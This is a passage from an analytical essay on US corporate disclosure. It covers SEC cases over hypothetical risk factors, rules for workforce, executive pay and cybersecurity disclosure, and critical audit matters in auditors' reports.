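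However, the SEC did not allege that the people who drafted the risk factors knew about the transfer. Facebook relied on quarterly meetings to identify events it might need to disclose, and several people who attended knew about the transfer, but nobody raised it. The employees who enforced the rules for developers never saw the draft warnings about developers misusing data, and Facebook didn't tell its auditors or outside disclosure lawyers about the incident.

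The SEC therefore charged Facebook with negligence, inaccurate reporting and a failure to maintain disclosure controls, the procedures meant to bring important facts to the people who write the filings. The controls charge comes closest to addressing the cause of this kind of boilerplate. A company can keep an outdated warning because its drafters never hear that anything has changed, a problem that advice on better writing would not fix.

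To use Section 17(a)(2), the SEC also had to link the warning to a sale of securities from which Facebook obtained money or property. It noted that Facebook incorporated its reports into the registration statements for its employee share plans, and that employees paid the company about $29 million to exercise their options. A company that sold no securities during the period would be harder to charge under this section, though Section 13(a) would still apply.

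Facebook's share price fell by nearly 7% on the first trading day after the acknowledgement, and kept falling that week. This suggests investors considered the news important. But newspapers reported at the same time that Cambridge Analytica had kept data it claimed to have deleted, so the fall doesn't show how investors would have reacted to an accurate warning in January 2016.

Facebook settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the SEC charged no individuals. In its announcement, *Facebook to Pay $100 Million for Misleading Investors* (2019), the SEC said that companies must not continue to "describe a risk as hypothetical when it has in fact happened", which is a rule any drafter can apply. The penalty was large for a case about a risk factor, but it was only about 0.2% of Facebook's 2018 revenue of $55.8 billion.

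### The settlements of October 2024

The SEC brought four more cases on one day in October 2024 and announced the penalties in *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures* (2024). All four arose from an attack on SolarWinds, whose Orion software many large organisations used to manage their networks. Hackers had hidden malicious code in Orion, which let them into customers' systems.

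| Company | Penalty | What it told investors | What was wrong, according to the SEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unisys | $4 million | Cyberattacks could harm its business | It knew of two intrusions in which hackers had taken gigabytes of data |
| Avaya | $1 million | A hacker had accessed a "limited number" of its emails | It knew the hacker had also accessed at least 145 files in its cloud storage |
| Check Point | $995,000 | A general account of intrusions and the risks they pose | The account stayed generic after an intrusion it knew about |
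| Mimecast | $990,000 | A hacker had taken some source code and accessed customers' credentials | It left out what kind of code the hacker took and how many encrypted credentials were involved |

The companies neither admitted nor denied the findings. The SEC based all four cases on negligence and also charged Unisys with poor disclosure controls. An SEC official said that the law against half-truths also applies to risk factors.

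Unisys, like Facebook, presented a past event as a hypothetical risk. Avaya and Mimecast had told investors about the attack and given some details, but the SEC objected that those details made the attack look less serious than it was. A company that describes an incident therefore takes on a further risk, because each fact it includes may make another omission misleading. This gives lawyers a reason to keep even a truthful account short.

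Willkie's *The SEC Settles Enforcement Actions with Four Companies for Cyber Disclosure Failures* (2024) explains that the SEC's case against Check Point went further than earlier ones. Check Point had disclosed that it encountered intrusions, or attempts at them, from time to time, so it hadn't presented them as purely hypothetical. The SEC still found the disclosure misleading because it was generic and not tailored to the company's actual risks.

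The pump maker's case illustrates the difference between a hypothetical warning and a generic one. "A supply interruption could harm our business" suggests that there is no interruption. "We experience supply interruptions from time to time" acknowledges that they happen, but could describe anything from a late delivery to a factory destroyed by fire. It is misleading only if readers infer that the interruptions so far have been minor. That inference is plausible but much weaker than the one from "could", and a court might decide that a merely generic warning is closer to silence than to a half-truth. Check Point settled, so no judge ruled on the SEC's theory.

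Two of the SEC's five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, opposed the charges. According to Holland & Knight's *Undeterred by the SolarWinds Storm* (2024), they accused the SEC of "playing Monday morning quarterback", meaning that it was using hindsight to criticise decisions companies had made under pressure. They argued that the SEC should treat companies that suffer cyberattacks as victims of a crime, and that it had penalised some of them for omitting details that would not matter to investors.

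Their main argument about risk factors was that these passages describe hypothetical events by nature, so an aggressive SEC could find fault with almost any company's. Companies would respond by filling the section with minor incidents, making it longer and less useful.

This is a strong argument against the Check Point case, where the company had no clear way of knowing how specific it had to be. It is weaker against the Unisys case, because Unisys could have avoided the charge by disclosing two intrusions it already knew about, and the materiality requirement means companies don't have to list every failed attack. But materiality is often uncertain in the weeks after an intrusion, so a cautious lawyer might still advise disclosing too much.

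### Where the appeal courts disagree

Investors have brought similar cases under Rule 10b-5, which has stricter requirements. Their most favourable rulings have come from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states.

The first important ruling, in 2021, concerned Google's parent company, Alphabet. In March 2018, Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data to outside developers for about three years. Alphabet didn't mention this in its next two quarterly reports, which stated that its risk factors had not materially changed. Investors sued, and the court allowed their claim to proceed. Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million to settle. The ruling shows that even a routine statement of "no material changes" can be a half-truth, because it repeats the old warning after the company has learned more.

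In 2023 the Ninth Circuit applied the Alphabet ruling to Facebook. The district court had dismissed the investors' lawsuit three times, reasoning that Facebook's warnings couldn't have misled anyone because the press had already reported Cambridge Analytica's misconduct. The appeals court said this reasoning "overlooks the reality of what Facebook knew" (quoted in The D&O Diary, *Ninth Circuit Revives in Part Facebook Privacy-Related Suit*, 2023). The court held that presenting the misuse of data as hypothetical could mislead investors even if nobody yet knew how much harm would follow.

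According to Justia's summary of *Amalgamated Bank v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023), the court revived claims about warnings that misuse of data could harm Facebook's business, reputation and competitive position, but rejected claims about warnings of security breaches and of the public losing trust in its products. Investors therefore have to match the past event to the particular risk in the warning.

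The court also dismissed the claim about Facebook's statement that it had found no wrongdoing, because the investors hadn't presented enough evidence of scienter. The SEC had called the same statement misleading in a complaint that didn't depend on proving intent.

Judge Bumatay disagreed with the majority about the risk factors. In his view, Facebook had warned of harm to its business, and the investors hadn't shown that this harm had occurred when the company filed its 10-K. In the pump maker's case, the question would be whether "an interruption could harm our business" becomes misleading when the plant closes, or only when the company begins to lose sales.

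Other appeal courts have taken narrower views:

- **The Third Circuit** ruled in 2017 for Globus Medical, which makes surgical implants. Globus had warned that losing a distributor could reduce its sales, when it had already decided to drop one. The court held that the risk in the warning was a fall in sales, and the investors hadn't shown that sales had fallen by then.
- **The First Circuit** ruled in 2021 for Keryx, a drug company that relied on a single manufacturer for its finished product and later ran out of supplies. It said a company can't warn of a possible ditch when it knows that the Grand Canyon is one foot away, but that the investors hadn't shown an interruption was nearly certain when Keryx gave its warnings.
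- **The Sixth Circuit** went furthest in 2015, in a case about the owner of KFC. It said that risk factors are "inherently prospective" and are not meant to tell investors what is already harming the company. But it did not publish this opinion as a precedent, so later courts don't have to follow it.

Keryx's position was close to that of the pump maker before the fire. Under the First Circuit's approach, a company can depend on one plant and give only a general warning about suppliers, as long as it doesn't know the plant is about to fail. The half-truth doctrine would require the pump maker to disclose at most the fire, not its eleven weeks of stock or the expiry of its contract.

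Facebook asked the Supreme Court to resolve the disagreement. The investors replied that there was no real conflict, because no appeals court had given risk factors complete immunity. The Court heard arguments in November 2024 but dismissed the appeal later that month without ruling on the question or giving reasons. The Ninth Circuit's decision therefore still stands, and companies face different standards depending on where investors sue them.

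In February 2026, the district court in Northern California granted part of Facebook's latest motion to dismiss and denied the rest (*In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation*, 2026). The case had still not reached trial, nine years after Facebook filed the first of the warnings the investors dispute.

### How the SolarWinds case ended

The SEC had also sued SolarWinds itself and its head of information security, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. According to Jenner & Block's *The SEC Charges SolarWinds and Its CISO with Fraud*, the SEC objected, among other things, that the cybersecurity warnings in the registration statement for the company's 2018 share offering were "generic and hypothetical". In the month of that offering, Brown had written in an internal presentation that the company's security left it "in a very vulnerable state".

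In July 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds, including the claims about risk factors. He found that the company had warned investors in stark terms about what a cyberattack could do to it. He added that the law did not require the greatest possible specificity, and that a very specific warning could backfire by showing hackers where to attack. Three months later, the SEC penalised Check Point for a generic warning.

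The judge did allow a fraud claim over the "Security Statement" on SolarWinds' website, which made specific claims about practices such as the company's controls over access to its systems. According to WilmerHale's *Making the Connection*, he wrote that the statement was misleading "by a wide margin" if the SEC's allegations were true. SolarWinds' specific claims about what it did therefore put it in more legal danger than its general warnings about what might go wrong. Fraud law should work this way, since the specific claims were the ones the SEC could show to be false, but the result also confirms the lawyer's view that vague text is safer.

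The SEC and SolarWinds reached a preliminary settlement in July 2025, according to Winston & Strawn's *SEC and SolarWinds Reach Settlement in Cybersecurity Case* (2025), but the SEC permanently dropped the case that November. It said the decision was discretionary and did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases, so the dismissal is not a formal rejection of the theory behind the Facebook settlement.

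Still, the SEC has clearly become less active. In the 2025 fiscal year, it brought 52 enforcement actions against public companies in the last months of the Biden administration and only four under the Trump administration, according to Winston & Strawn's *SEC and SolarWinds Litigation Dismissed Following Joint Stipulation* (2025). These counts include every kind of violation, and new administrations often start slowly, so the drop is weak evidence about hypothetical-risk cases in particular.

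The change in leadership is better evidence of which cases the SEC will bring. Uyeda, who had opposed the October 2024 settlements, became acting chair in January 2025. His successor, Paul Atkins, suggested the safe harbour for publicised events. The SEC under Atkins seems unlikely to bring another case like Check Point's. It could still bring one like Facebook's, where the company knew of a specific event and had not disclosed it. The safe harbour he suggested would not protect a company that hid its own accident.

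### Specific facts or a new stock phrase

A company can correct a hypothetical-risk statement in two ways. After the fire, the pump maker could write:

> On 3 February a fire closed the Malaysian plant that makes all our motors. The owner expects to reopen it in June. Our stock will run out in April.

Or it could write:

> We have experienced, and may in the future experience, interruptions in supply, which could harm our business.

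The second version no longer suggests that nothing has happened. But it doesn't mention the fire, and almost any manufacturer could use it. It will also remain true for as long as the company exists, so unlike the first version, it will never need revising.

No published study appears to have measured which kind of correction companies make after these penalties and rulings. A study could look for companies that changed "could" to "have experienced" after the Alphabet or Facebook rulings, and check whether they also added dates, amounts or named events. It could also compare companies based in the Ninth Circuit with similar ones elsewhere, but the rulings may affect both groups because companies can be sued outside their home state and law firms advise clients nationwide.

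Without such a study, the best evidence is how companies respond to similar pressures, which suggests they would use the stock phrase. Cazier and colleagues found that companies already borrow wording that a judge has accepted. Lawyers' advice after the Ninth Circuit's rulings also concentrates on wording. Conventus Law, for example, sensibly tells drafters not to describe risks "in hypothetical terms" when those risks have already occurred, but a company can follow this advice by changing a verb.

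The Check Point settlement was the one serious attempt to close this loophole, since the company had already acknowledged that it encountered intrusions. If the SEC had brought more such cases and won them in court, using the stock phrase might have become legally risky. For now, the phrase is probably safe for most companies, unless the event behind it is so serious that "have experienced interruptions" is itself a half-truth. The pump maker's fire may well be that serious, but a two-day delay would not be.

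The penalties may have changed companies' internal procedures more than the wording of their filings. Facebook's settlement gave other companies a reason to have staff who handle incidents talk to those who draft the filings. That could make disclosure more accurate even where the wording remains general, because the drafters learn what has happened and have to decide whether it is material. But outsiders can't observe these conversations, and the public record doesn't show how many companies changed their procedures.

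## General principles or required items: workforce, pay and cybersecurity disclosure

The law against half-truths lets companies stay silent about most things, so a regulator that wants a particular fact usually has to require it. The regulator can require companies to disclose whatever is material about their workforce (a principles-based requirement) or their exact number of employees (a line-item requirement).

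Supporters of principles argue that companies differ too much for one list of required items to suit them all. They also argue that a fixed list goes out of date as businesses change and invites box-ticking, in which a company fills in each item and explains nothing. Supporters of required items reply that investors can't compare companies that each choose their own content, and that many companies will choose to say very little. The SEC has used a principle for workforce disclosure, and has mixed principles and required items in different ways for executive pay and cybersecurity.

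### The workforce rule of 2020

The SEC used to require companies to disclose only one fact about their workforce, the number of employees. In 2017, investors managing more than $4 trillion petitioned it to require more. The SEC responded in 2020, in the same package that changed the rules on risk factors. Under Item 101(c) of Regulation S-K, companies must now describe their "human capital resources", including any "measures or objectives that the registrant focuses on in managing the business". This applies only where the information is material to understanding the business as a whole.

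The rule mentions attracting, developing and retaining staff, but the SEC stressed that these were "examples of potentially relevant subjects, not mandates". It refused to define "human capital" because the meaning may change over time and differ between industries. It also refused to require figures that many investors wanted, such as staff turnover and the numbers of full-time, part-time and temporary workers. Headcount is the only figure the rule names. The SEC had proposed dropping it, and a company can still leave it out if it isn't material.

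The SEC noted that a company must disclose its employee turnover if the figure is material, even if no rule specifically requires it. In theory, this principle demands more than any list of required items, because it covers every material fact about the workforce. But the company makes the first decision about what is material, and outsiders who don't know its turnover can hardly dispute that decision.

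The SEC also doubted that required figures would be comparable, since companies calculate them differently. Suppose the invented pump maker has 1,000 permanent staff and 100 temporary workers. In one year, 120 permanent staff resign, the company dismisses another 60, and all the temporary workers leave. Its turnover is 12% if it counts only resignations, 18% if it adds dismissals, and 25% if it also includes the temporary workers. A regulator can solve this problem by prescribing the formula, as the SEC already does when companies value the shares they award to executives.

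### What companies wrote about their workers

Companies wrote more about their workforces under the new rule, even though it was general. Gordon, Larcker and Yu (2021), in *Human Capital Disclosure*, examined the first 100 annual reports that companies worth at least $1 billion filed under it. The median workforce disclosure grew from 84 words to 782, but 57% of the companies gave no figures beyond headcount and union membership, which some had reported before.

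The aerospace company Heico, for example, wrote that it was committed to efforts to "foster an inclusive work environment that supports the global workforce". The truck maker Navistar reported 0.92 recordable injuries per 100 employees. An investor can compare Navistar's figure with last year's or a competitor's, but can't do the same with Heico's sentence. Gordon and colleagues chose the earliest filers because these companies had not yet seen what their peers would write. The filers' text was still mostly generic, so companies can produce boilerplate without copying one another.

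*Corporate Human Capital Disclosures* (Demers, Wang and Wu, 2022), a larger study, covered the first disclosures of 3,668 companies. The median length was 430 words, but the shortest 5% had 38 words or fewer and the longest 5% had at least 1,313. On average, the workforce text contained about 65 specific terms per thousand words, compared with 88 in the rest of the business description section. The workforce text also used nearly four times as many positive words as negative ones.

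The disclosures varied more between companies than the rest of the business section did, even within an industry, so companies were writing their vague text in their own words, at least at first. Those that filed later in the year wrote longer and more similar text with a smaller share of numbers. Demers and colleagues interpret this as companies learning from earlier filers how to appear compliant. That is plausible, but each company appears in the data only once, so the trend compares different companies. The researchers controlled for size, profitability and several other characteristics, but companies whose financial years end in different months may differ in other ways.

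The share of numbers is also an imperfect measure. "We had 412 employees on 31 December" would score high but gives an investor almost no information. Companies that wrote fewer than 100 words did score higher on both numbers and specificity.

Bourveau, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Human Capital Disclosures* by reading the reports and recording by hand every workforce figure except total headcount. They followed 2,395 companies through annual reports filed between 2018 and 2023.

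| Share of companies | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Heading containing "human capital" | under 1% | over 85% |
| At least one workforce figure | 40% | 72% |
| A figure on diversity | under 2% | 35% by 2023 |
| A figure on recruitment or turnover | under 2% | 20% |
| A figure that an outside standard recommends for the industry | 9% | 25% |

Bourveau and colleagues did not compare these companies with any that were exempt from the rule, and the pandemic and the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020 had also increased interest in workers' conditions. Some of the increase might have happened without the rule. But the rule probably contributed, because the use of figures had been flat for three years and rose immediately after the rule took effect.

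Companies in the same industry did not settle on common figures afterward. The Sustainability Accounting Standards Board, an outside standard-setter, recommends different figures for different industries. For 98% of those figures, fewer than three-quarters of the companies in the relevant industry disclosed the figure. The SEC hoped that flexibility would produce more meaningful disclosure, and for some companies it may have, but the investors who predicted that they would be unable to compare companies were right.

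### Which figures companies left out

Collecting data across many countries is expensive, and Bourveau and colleagues found that companies mentioning more foreign countries were less likely to break down their workforce by place or function. But cost can't explain every omission. Large US employers already give the government a breakdown of their staff by race, sex and type of job, yet the research firm Intelligize found that breakdown in only 16 of the more than 400 early filings it reviewed, according to Law360's *Most Firms Withhold Hard Data In Human Capital Disclosures*.

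Companies with worse safety records, measured by incidents the federal workplace safety agency identified, were less likely to publish safety figures. They were no less likely to publish other workforce figures, which suggests that they were hiding a weakness and not just disclosing little in general. Almost all the managers interviewed at 16 companies said that companies typically report figures that fit their preferred story. Most also said that publishing a figure once commits a company to publishing it again, even if it gets worse.

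Assuming the worst about any company that omits its injury rate doesn't work well for investors when good companies also omit theirs, whether because the data are expensive to collect or because they don't want to commit themselves. A company with a bad record can then omit its rate without standing out. A line item prevents this by making the omission a breach of the rule.

The recent retreat from diversity disclosure shows how unstable voluntary content can be. The share of S&P 500 companies that included something about diversity in their 10-K fell from 97% in 2024 to 55% by early 2026, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Evolving Legal and Regulatory Dynamics for DEI Challenges*. *Five Years of Evolving Form 10-K Human Capital Disclosures* (Duru, Lapitskaya and Titera, 2026) found that the abbreviation "DEI", for diversity, equity and inclusion, had disappeared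 from the workforce disclosures of the 100 companies it follows. *Human Capital Disclosure Trends* (Morrison, 2026) notes that 85% of these companies shortened their disclosure.

The companies' workforces cannot have changed that quickly, but the political and legal risk of discussing diversity had. Investors lost little when companies deleted passages like Heico's, but some companies also stopped publishing useful data. ESG Dive (2025) reports that the share of S&P 500 companies that published figures on women in management fell from 71.2% to 55.1% in a single year. An investor who wanted to track these figures over ten years could not rely on a general principle to make companies publish them.

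### Executive pay under Item 402

Executive pay has much stricter rules. Item 402 of Regulation S-K requires tables showing what each top executive received, including salary, bonus, share awards and perks such as personal flights on the company's plane. The company must also explain how and why it chose those amounts, in a narrative called the Compensation Discussion and Analysis. Most of this appears in the proxy statement, the document a company sends shareholders before they vote.

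The tables let investors compare chief executives' pay, but investors can't tell from a figure of $14 million what the directors were trying to reward. The narrative can explain this, and the tables give readers definite amounts to ask about, as SEC staff did in their 2007 review of pay disclosures.

Item 402 also shows how line items can become outdated. Its current structure dates largely from 1992 and 2006, and Congress has since required several additions. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) reports that investors complain the tables make it hard to follow a share award from when a company grants it to when the executive receives the shares.

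### The proposal of November 2026

On 13 November 2026 the SEC proposed rewriting Item 402 to make it "more principles-based". The table lists the main changes, as the SEC (2026) and Morrison Foerster describe them.

| Subject | Current rule | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Executives covered | Typically five or more | Usually two, the chief executive and the chief financial officer |
| Main tables | Four | Three, on pay granted, pay earned and the status of share awards |
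| Perks | Reportable from a total of $10,000 per executive | Reportable from a total of $150,000 per executive |
| Narrative | A list of 15 example topics | Three required topics |

The proposal would also simplify how companies must compare executives' pay with company performance, and the chief executive's pay with the median employee's.

Supporters of these changes argue that the current rules bury important facts under unimportant ones. Atkins made this argument about the whole regulation in *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (January 2026), citing a Supreme Court opinion that warned against burying shareholders in trivial information. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Commends SEC Executive Compensation Rulemaking* (2026) adds that the rules have become so complex that they "often don't present a clear picture" of pay. Investors partly agree, since many told the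 SEC that current disclosure is repetitive.

But investors supported the existing rules more than companies did. The advocacy group Better Markets objects that the proposal would cut information investors use to judge whether chief executives are overpaid, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog group says SEC plan would let companies hide executive pay details* (2026). For example, a company would not normally have to report $140,000 in personal flights for its chief executive. That sum is trivial to a company worth $50 billion, but some investors treat generous perks as a sign that directors are not supervising the chief executive closely.

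The savings may also be smaller than they look. US tax law limits the deduction a company can take for the pay of its three best-paid officers other than the chief executive and chief financial officer. So companies would still have to identify these officers and calculate their pay, even though they would no longer publish it.

The most useful part of the proposal is its new tables. WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026) explains that one would track each share award every year until the executive receives or loses it. The SEC is proposing to replace an outdated required item with a better one. This weakens the argument that required items must be replaced with general principles once they become outdated, though the SEC took 20 years to propose the update.

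The proposal also contains a sensible protection against selective disclosure. A company could volunteer the pay of other executives, but it would have to complete all three tables for each of them, not just the one that made their pay look modest. The workforce rule has no equivalent, so a company can report a low injury rate and omit high turnover.

The narrative would depend more on the company's judgement. Morrison Foerster expects practice to take years to develop and perhaps to differ between industries. It also expects SEC comments and legal risk to shift from formatting mistakes to material omissions. Staff can find a formatting mistake by reading the document, but often need outside information to find an omission. Reviewing the looser narrative would therefore take more staff time, and the review programme has been losing staff.

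The proposal is not yet law, so companies must follow the current rules in their 2027 proxy statements. The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal appears in the Federal Register. If the SEC adopted the changes in 2027, companies whose fiscal year is the calendar year would first have to follow them in 2029.

### Cybersecurity: required topics and required reports

The SEC's cybersecurity rule of 2023 combines the two approaches differently. One part applies every year. In its 10-K, a company must describe how it manages cybersecurity risk, how its board oversees that risk, and which managers are responsible and what expertise they have. The rule fixes the topics but requires no figures. The pump maker could go a long way towards meeting it with this:

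> We maintain processes to identify, assess and manage material cybersecurity risks. Our audit committee oversees these risks and receives regular reports from our head of information security, who has extensive experience in the field.

An investor learns which committee is in charge, which is a small but definite fact. The rest would suit thousands of companies.

The other part applies after an incident. Under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for reporting important events between regular reports, a company must disclose the nature, scope and timing of any cybersecurity incident it considers material, and the incident's actual or likely effects. Loeb & Loeb's *SEC Director of Corporate Finance Issues Guidance on Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents* explains that the company has four business days to do so from the date it decides the incident is material. The company must make that decision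 "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the attack, according to *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide from a vendor of SEC data.

The first reports under this rule contained little information. The law firm Debevoise (2024) found nine early filers that identified no material impact. Most stated that the incident had not materially affected their operations and that they had not determined it was reasonably likely to affect their finances. The second statement closely follows the rule's wording, so a line item had produced a new stock phrase within months. By the time of Debevoise's (2025) review of the first year, 26 companies had filed such reports. The review described an early "flurry" of filings that reported no material impact. Bloomberg Law's *2024's SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) concluded that companies reported quickly but gave little more than "the bare minimum" of detail.

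These accounts may be short for innocent reasons. A company rarely knows much about an attack after four days, and some of these companies were probably reporting immaterial incidents to be safe. The SolarWinds settlements later gave lawyers another reason to keep such accounts short.

In May 2024, SEC staff told companies to use the mandatory Item 1.05 only for material incidents and the voluntary Item 8.01 for others. Companies seem to have followed this guidance. Of the 41 that reported incidents from April 2024 onward, 26 used Item 8.01 and 15 used Item 1.05, according to Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025). The firm also found that recent reports, especially the mandatory ones, gave more detail about which systems and data the attackers had reached. Some of this improvement may have come from companies moving minor incidents out of Item 1.05, which left reports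 of serious attacks with more to describe.

When only material incidents appear under Item 1.05, investors learn something important from the filing even if its text is vague. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incident Disclosures* (Block, 2025) found that share prices fell on average after such filings, with larger falls at smaller companies. This suggests that investors learned something, though the finding can't separate the effect of the details from the effect of a company reporting a material incident at all.

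The rule's future is uncertain. In May 2025 several banking associations asked the SEC to repeal the incident-reporting requirement, partly on the grounds that public disclosure conflicts with confidential reporting to other authorities, LexBlog reports. The SEC was still listing public comments on their petition in December 2025 and does not appear to have repealed the requirement since. It has, however, withdrawn proposed cybersecurity rules for investment companies and advisers, according to CyberScoop.

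### Which facts suit which kind of rule

None of these studies compares similar companies disclosing the same subject under different kinds of rule. Pay is also easier to measure than workforce quality, so some of the difference between pay and workforce disclosures comes from the subject. The evidence still supports some fairly confident conclusions.

Required items work best for facts that every company has and can calculate by the same formula, such as an executive's pay or the number of injuries per 100 employees. They matter most for unflattering facts, which companies tend to omit when they have a choice. They also suit events, because a regulator can set a deadline for reporting each one. They work poorly for explanations. If a company must state whether an incident had a material impact, it can repeat the rule's wording without explaining further.

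General principles work better than required items for getting companies to explain their reasons and to disclose facts that nobody thought to list. No required item written in 2019 would have covered how a pandemic might close a company's factories, but the SEC's staff saw detailed accounts of this in 2020 under rules that required only material information. The pandemic was a favourable case because investors were already asking about it, and a principle is much weaker when only the company knows that there is something to disclose.

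Combining general principles with required items works when a required figure gives the company something specific to explain. Suppose a rule made a pump maker publish its staff turnover, using a standard formula, and explain any large change. If turnover rose from 12% to 25%, a paragraph about the company's "commitment to attracting talent" would clearly not explain the rise. The company would have a reason to say that a competitor had opened a factory nearby and hired away its technicians. The annual cybersecurity disclosure has no such figure to show that a bland description is inadequate.

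Someone also has to read the explanation and ask for a better one, as SEC staff did with executive pay in 2007. The regulator has to prevent companies from volunteering only their good figures and revise its list before the items become obsolete. This takes staff and regular rule-making, so a mixture costs more to run than a principle. A regulator with few staff may get more from a short list of well-defined figures than from a long narrative that nobody checks.

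## Critical audit matters in auditors' reports

Auditors know much more about a company than its shareholders do. They read its contracts, question its managers' estimates and find out which figures are hard to check. A regulator that wants specific text can therefore ask the auditor to write some of it, as the UK has done since 2013 and the US since 2019. But the company pays its auditor, and American auditors have fallen into writing boilerplate, much like the companies they audit.

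### From pass or fail to an explanation

For decades, an audit report gave the auditor's opinion on the accounts and little else. If the accounts passed, the auditor signed a standard statement that was nearly the same for every company. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for the auditors of US public companies and inspects their work. Its *The Auditor's Report on an Audit of Financial Statements* (2017) notes that the American report had barely changed since the 1940s, while company accounts had come to depend increasingly on estimates.

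A US Treasury committee recommended a fuller auditor's report in 2008, and some investors later said it would have helped them before and during that year's financial crisis. The PCAOB began work in 2010 and consulted the public three times before it adopted a new standard. Investors and the larger audit firms broadly supported the idea. Companies and members of their audit committees, the directors who oversee the audit, mostly opposed it, arguing that information about a company should come from the company.

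The UK's Financial Reporting Council acted sooner, and from 2013 required auditors of major listed companies to describe the risks of error that had most affected their work, the size of error they treated as material, and what the audit had covered. British auditors now call the difficult areas of an audit "key audit matters", the term used in international standards.

### What AS 3101 requires

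The American standard, the PCAOB's *AS 3101*, defines a critical audit matter as one that the auditor discussed, or should have discussed, with the audit committee. The matter must relate to material accounts or disclosures and have involved "especially challenging, subjective, or complex auditor judgment". Auditors weigh factors such as how uncertain an estimate is and whether they needed specialist help. The PCAOB expects most audits to have at least one critical audit matter. The standard took effect for the largest companies in 2019 and for most others at the end of 2020. It exempts some groups, such as investment funds and many recently listed companies.

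For each matter, the auditor must:

- identify it
- describe the main reasons it was critical
- describe how the audit addressed it
- refer to the relevant accounts or disclosures

Suppose the invented pump maker owns a large stock of motors for an old model of pump. If hospitals stop buying that model, the motors will be worth little, so their value depends on a sales forecast. The auditor could write this:

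> Auditing the inventory reserve was complex because management makes subjective assumptions about future demand. We tested controls over the process and evaluated the significant assumptions.

Or it could write this:

> The company values these motors at $38 million, assuming it will sell 9,000 more of the old pumps. It sold 5,200 last year and has orders for 2,100. We compared past forecasts with actual sales and found that the company had overestimated demand in three of the last four years. We considered the forecast of 9,000 optimistic but within a reasonable range.

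The first version would suit the auditor of almost any manufacturer.

The PCAOB tried to prevent boilerplate descriptions of critical audit matters. Its staff asked auditors about their practice runs with clients and reviewed the methods of 10 firms that audit about 85% of the largest companies. In 2019 guidance, the staff told auditors to tailor each description to the particular audit and warned that general statements, such as one about testing the company's controls, are typically not useful to readers by themselves.

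However, AS 3101 doesn't require much of what makes the second version useful. It says the auditor "may describe" the outcome of its work, so that version's last sentence is optional. Auditors also aren't expected to reveal facts the company hasn't published, unless the facts are needed to explain the matter. If the pump maker has never disclosed the $38 million or the 9,000 pumps, its auditor has a good reason to leave them out.

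### Boeing and Rolls-Royce

The PCAOB's Investor Advisory Group now picks the three most useful critical audit matters of each year from public nominations. Two of its choices from 2024 annual reports concern the estimates behind long-term contracts. A company that agrees to build an aircraft at a fixed price, for example, has to estimate its future costs before it knows whether it will make a profit.

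The person who nominated Deloitte's text on Boeing's fixed-price development contracts praised it for explaining how the auditor had dealt with the problem. PwC's text on Rolls-Royce also included its finding that the company's estimates were "materially appropriate in the context of the financial statements taken as a whole", as Ho reports in *PCAOB Advisory Group Report Calls for Improved Critical Audit Matters*. The investor who nominated this text singled out that sentence, because investors want to know what auditors found as well as what they did.

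But PwC's sentence could follow a description of almost any estimate at any company that passes its audit. In it, PwC reports that the estimates are acceptable, which passing the audit already implies, but not whether they are cautious or optimistic. An auditor can therefore report a finding and still write boilerplate. AS 3101 also forbids American auditors from using language that implies a separate opinion on the matter. A clear finding can come close to breaking that rule, so leaving the finding out is safer.

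Jared Goodman, who manages investments for a Colorado public pension fund, told the group that British reports often contain conclusions and figures that American ones lack. He said the UK "continues to lead the world" in the quality of auditors' reports. One reason may be that EU law, which the UK adopted while it was a member, requires auditors to give their key observations where relevant.

The nominations offer only limited support for Goodman's view. In the first round, seven people or organisations nominated 26 matters, according to the PCAOB Investor Advisory Group's *Most Decision-Useful Critical or Key Audit Matters for 2023* (2024). Fifteen of the 26 followed the international format, but all three winners were American, and the same analyst, Jack Ciesielski, had nominated them. The process shows what a few engaged investors consider good text, but it can't measure the average report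 in either country.

### Fewer matters, on familiar subjects

The number of matters in American reports is easier to measure, and the data provider Ideagen has counted them since 2020. The first three rows come from its *2024 Critical Audit Matters Report*, and the last comes from its later five-year review, *Critical audit matters*.

| Fiscal year | Average matters per report that had any | Share of those reports with only one |
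|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.51 | 61% |
| 2021 | 1.38 | 70% |
| 2022 | 1.34 | 73% |
| 2024 | 1.27 | 77% |

The average fell even among the largest companies, from 1.69 in 2020 to 1.43 in 2022, according to a PCAOB analysis described in Intelligize's *No CAM Do*. The rule's later extension to smaller companies, whose audits are usually simpler, therefore doesn't explain the fall. The pandemic may explain part of it, since it made many estimates unusually uncertain in 2020, but the average was still falling in 2024.

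The share of all audit reports with at least one matter rose from 62% in 2020 (Cooley PubCo, 2024) to 68% in 2024 (Ideagen, *The mystery of the missing going concern critical audit matters*). Based on these figures and the table, reports with exactly one matter grew from about 38% of all reports to 52%, while those with two or more fell from 24% to 16%. Auditors seem to be settling on one matter per report, the minimum the PCAOB said it expected.

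Martin Baumann, the PCAOB's chief auditor when it wrote the standard, blames the small number of critical audit matters reported on the word "especially" in the definition. He told the Investor Advisory Group that auditors had read it more narrowly than the PCAOB intended, and suggested replacing it with "more". Almost every audit involves some judgements that are more difficult than others, so auditors would find it harder to report only one matter.

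Ciesielski gave examples of what the narrow reading leaves out. Berkshire Hathaway's energy businesses made up about 14% of its assets, and auditors of comparable utilities report critical audit matters, but Berkshire's auditor reported none about energy. Moderna's research spending equalled 73% of its revenue, but its auditor didn't mention the spending. These omissions aren't necessarily mistakes, since a large figure can be easy to audit.

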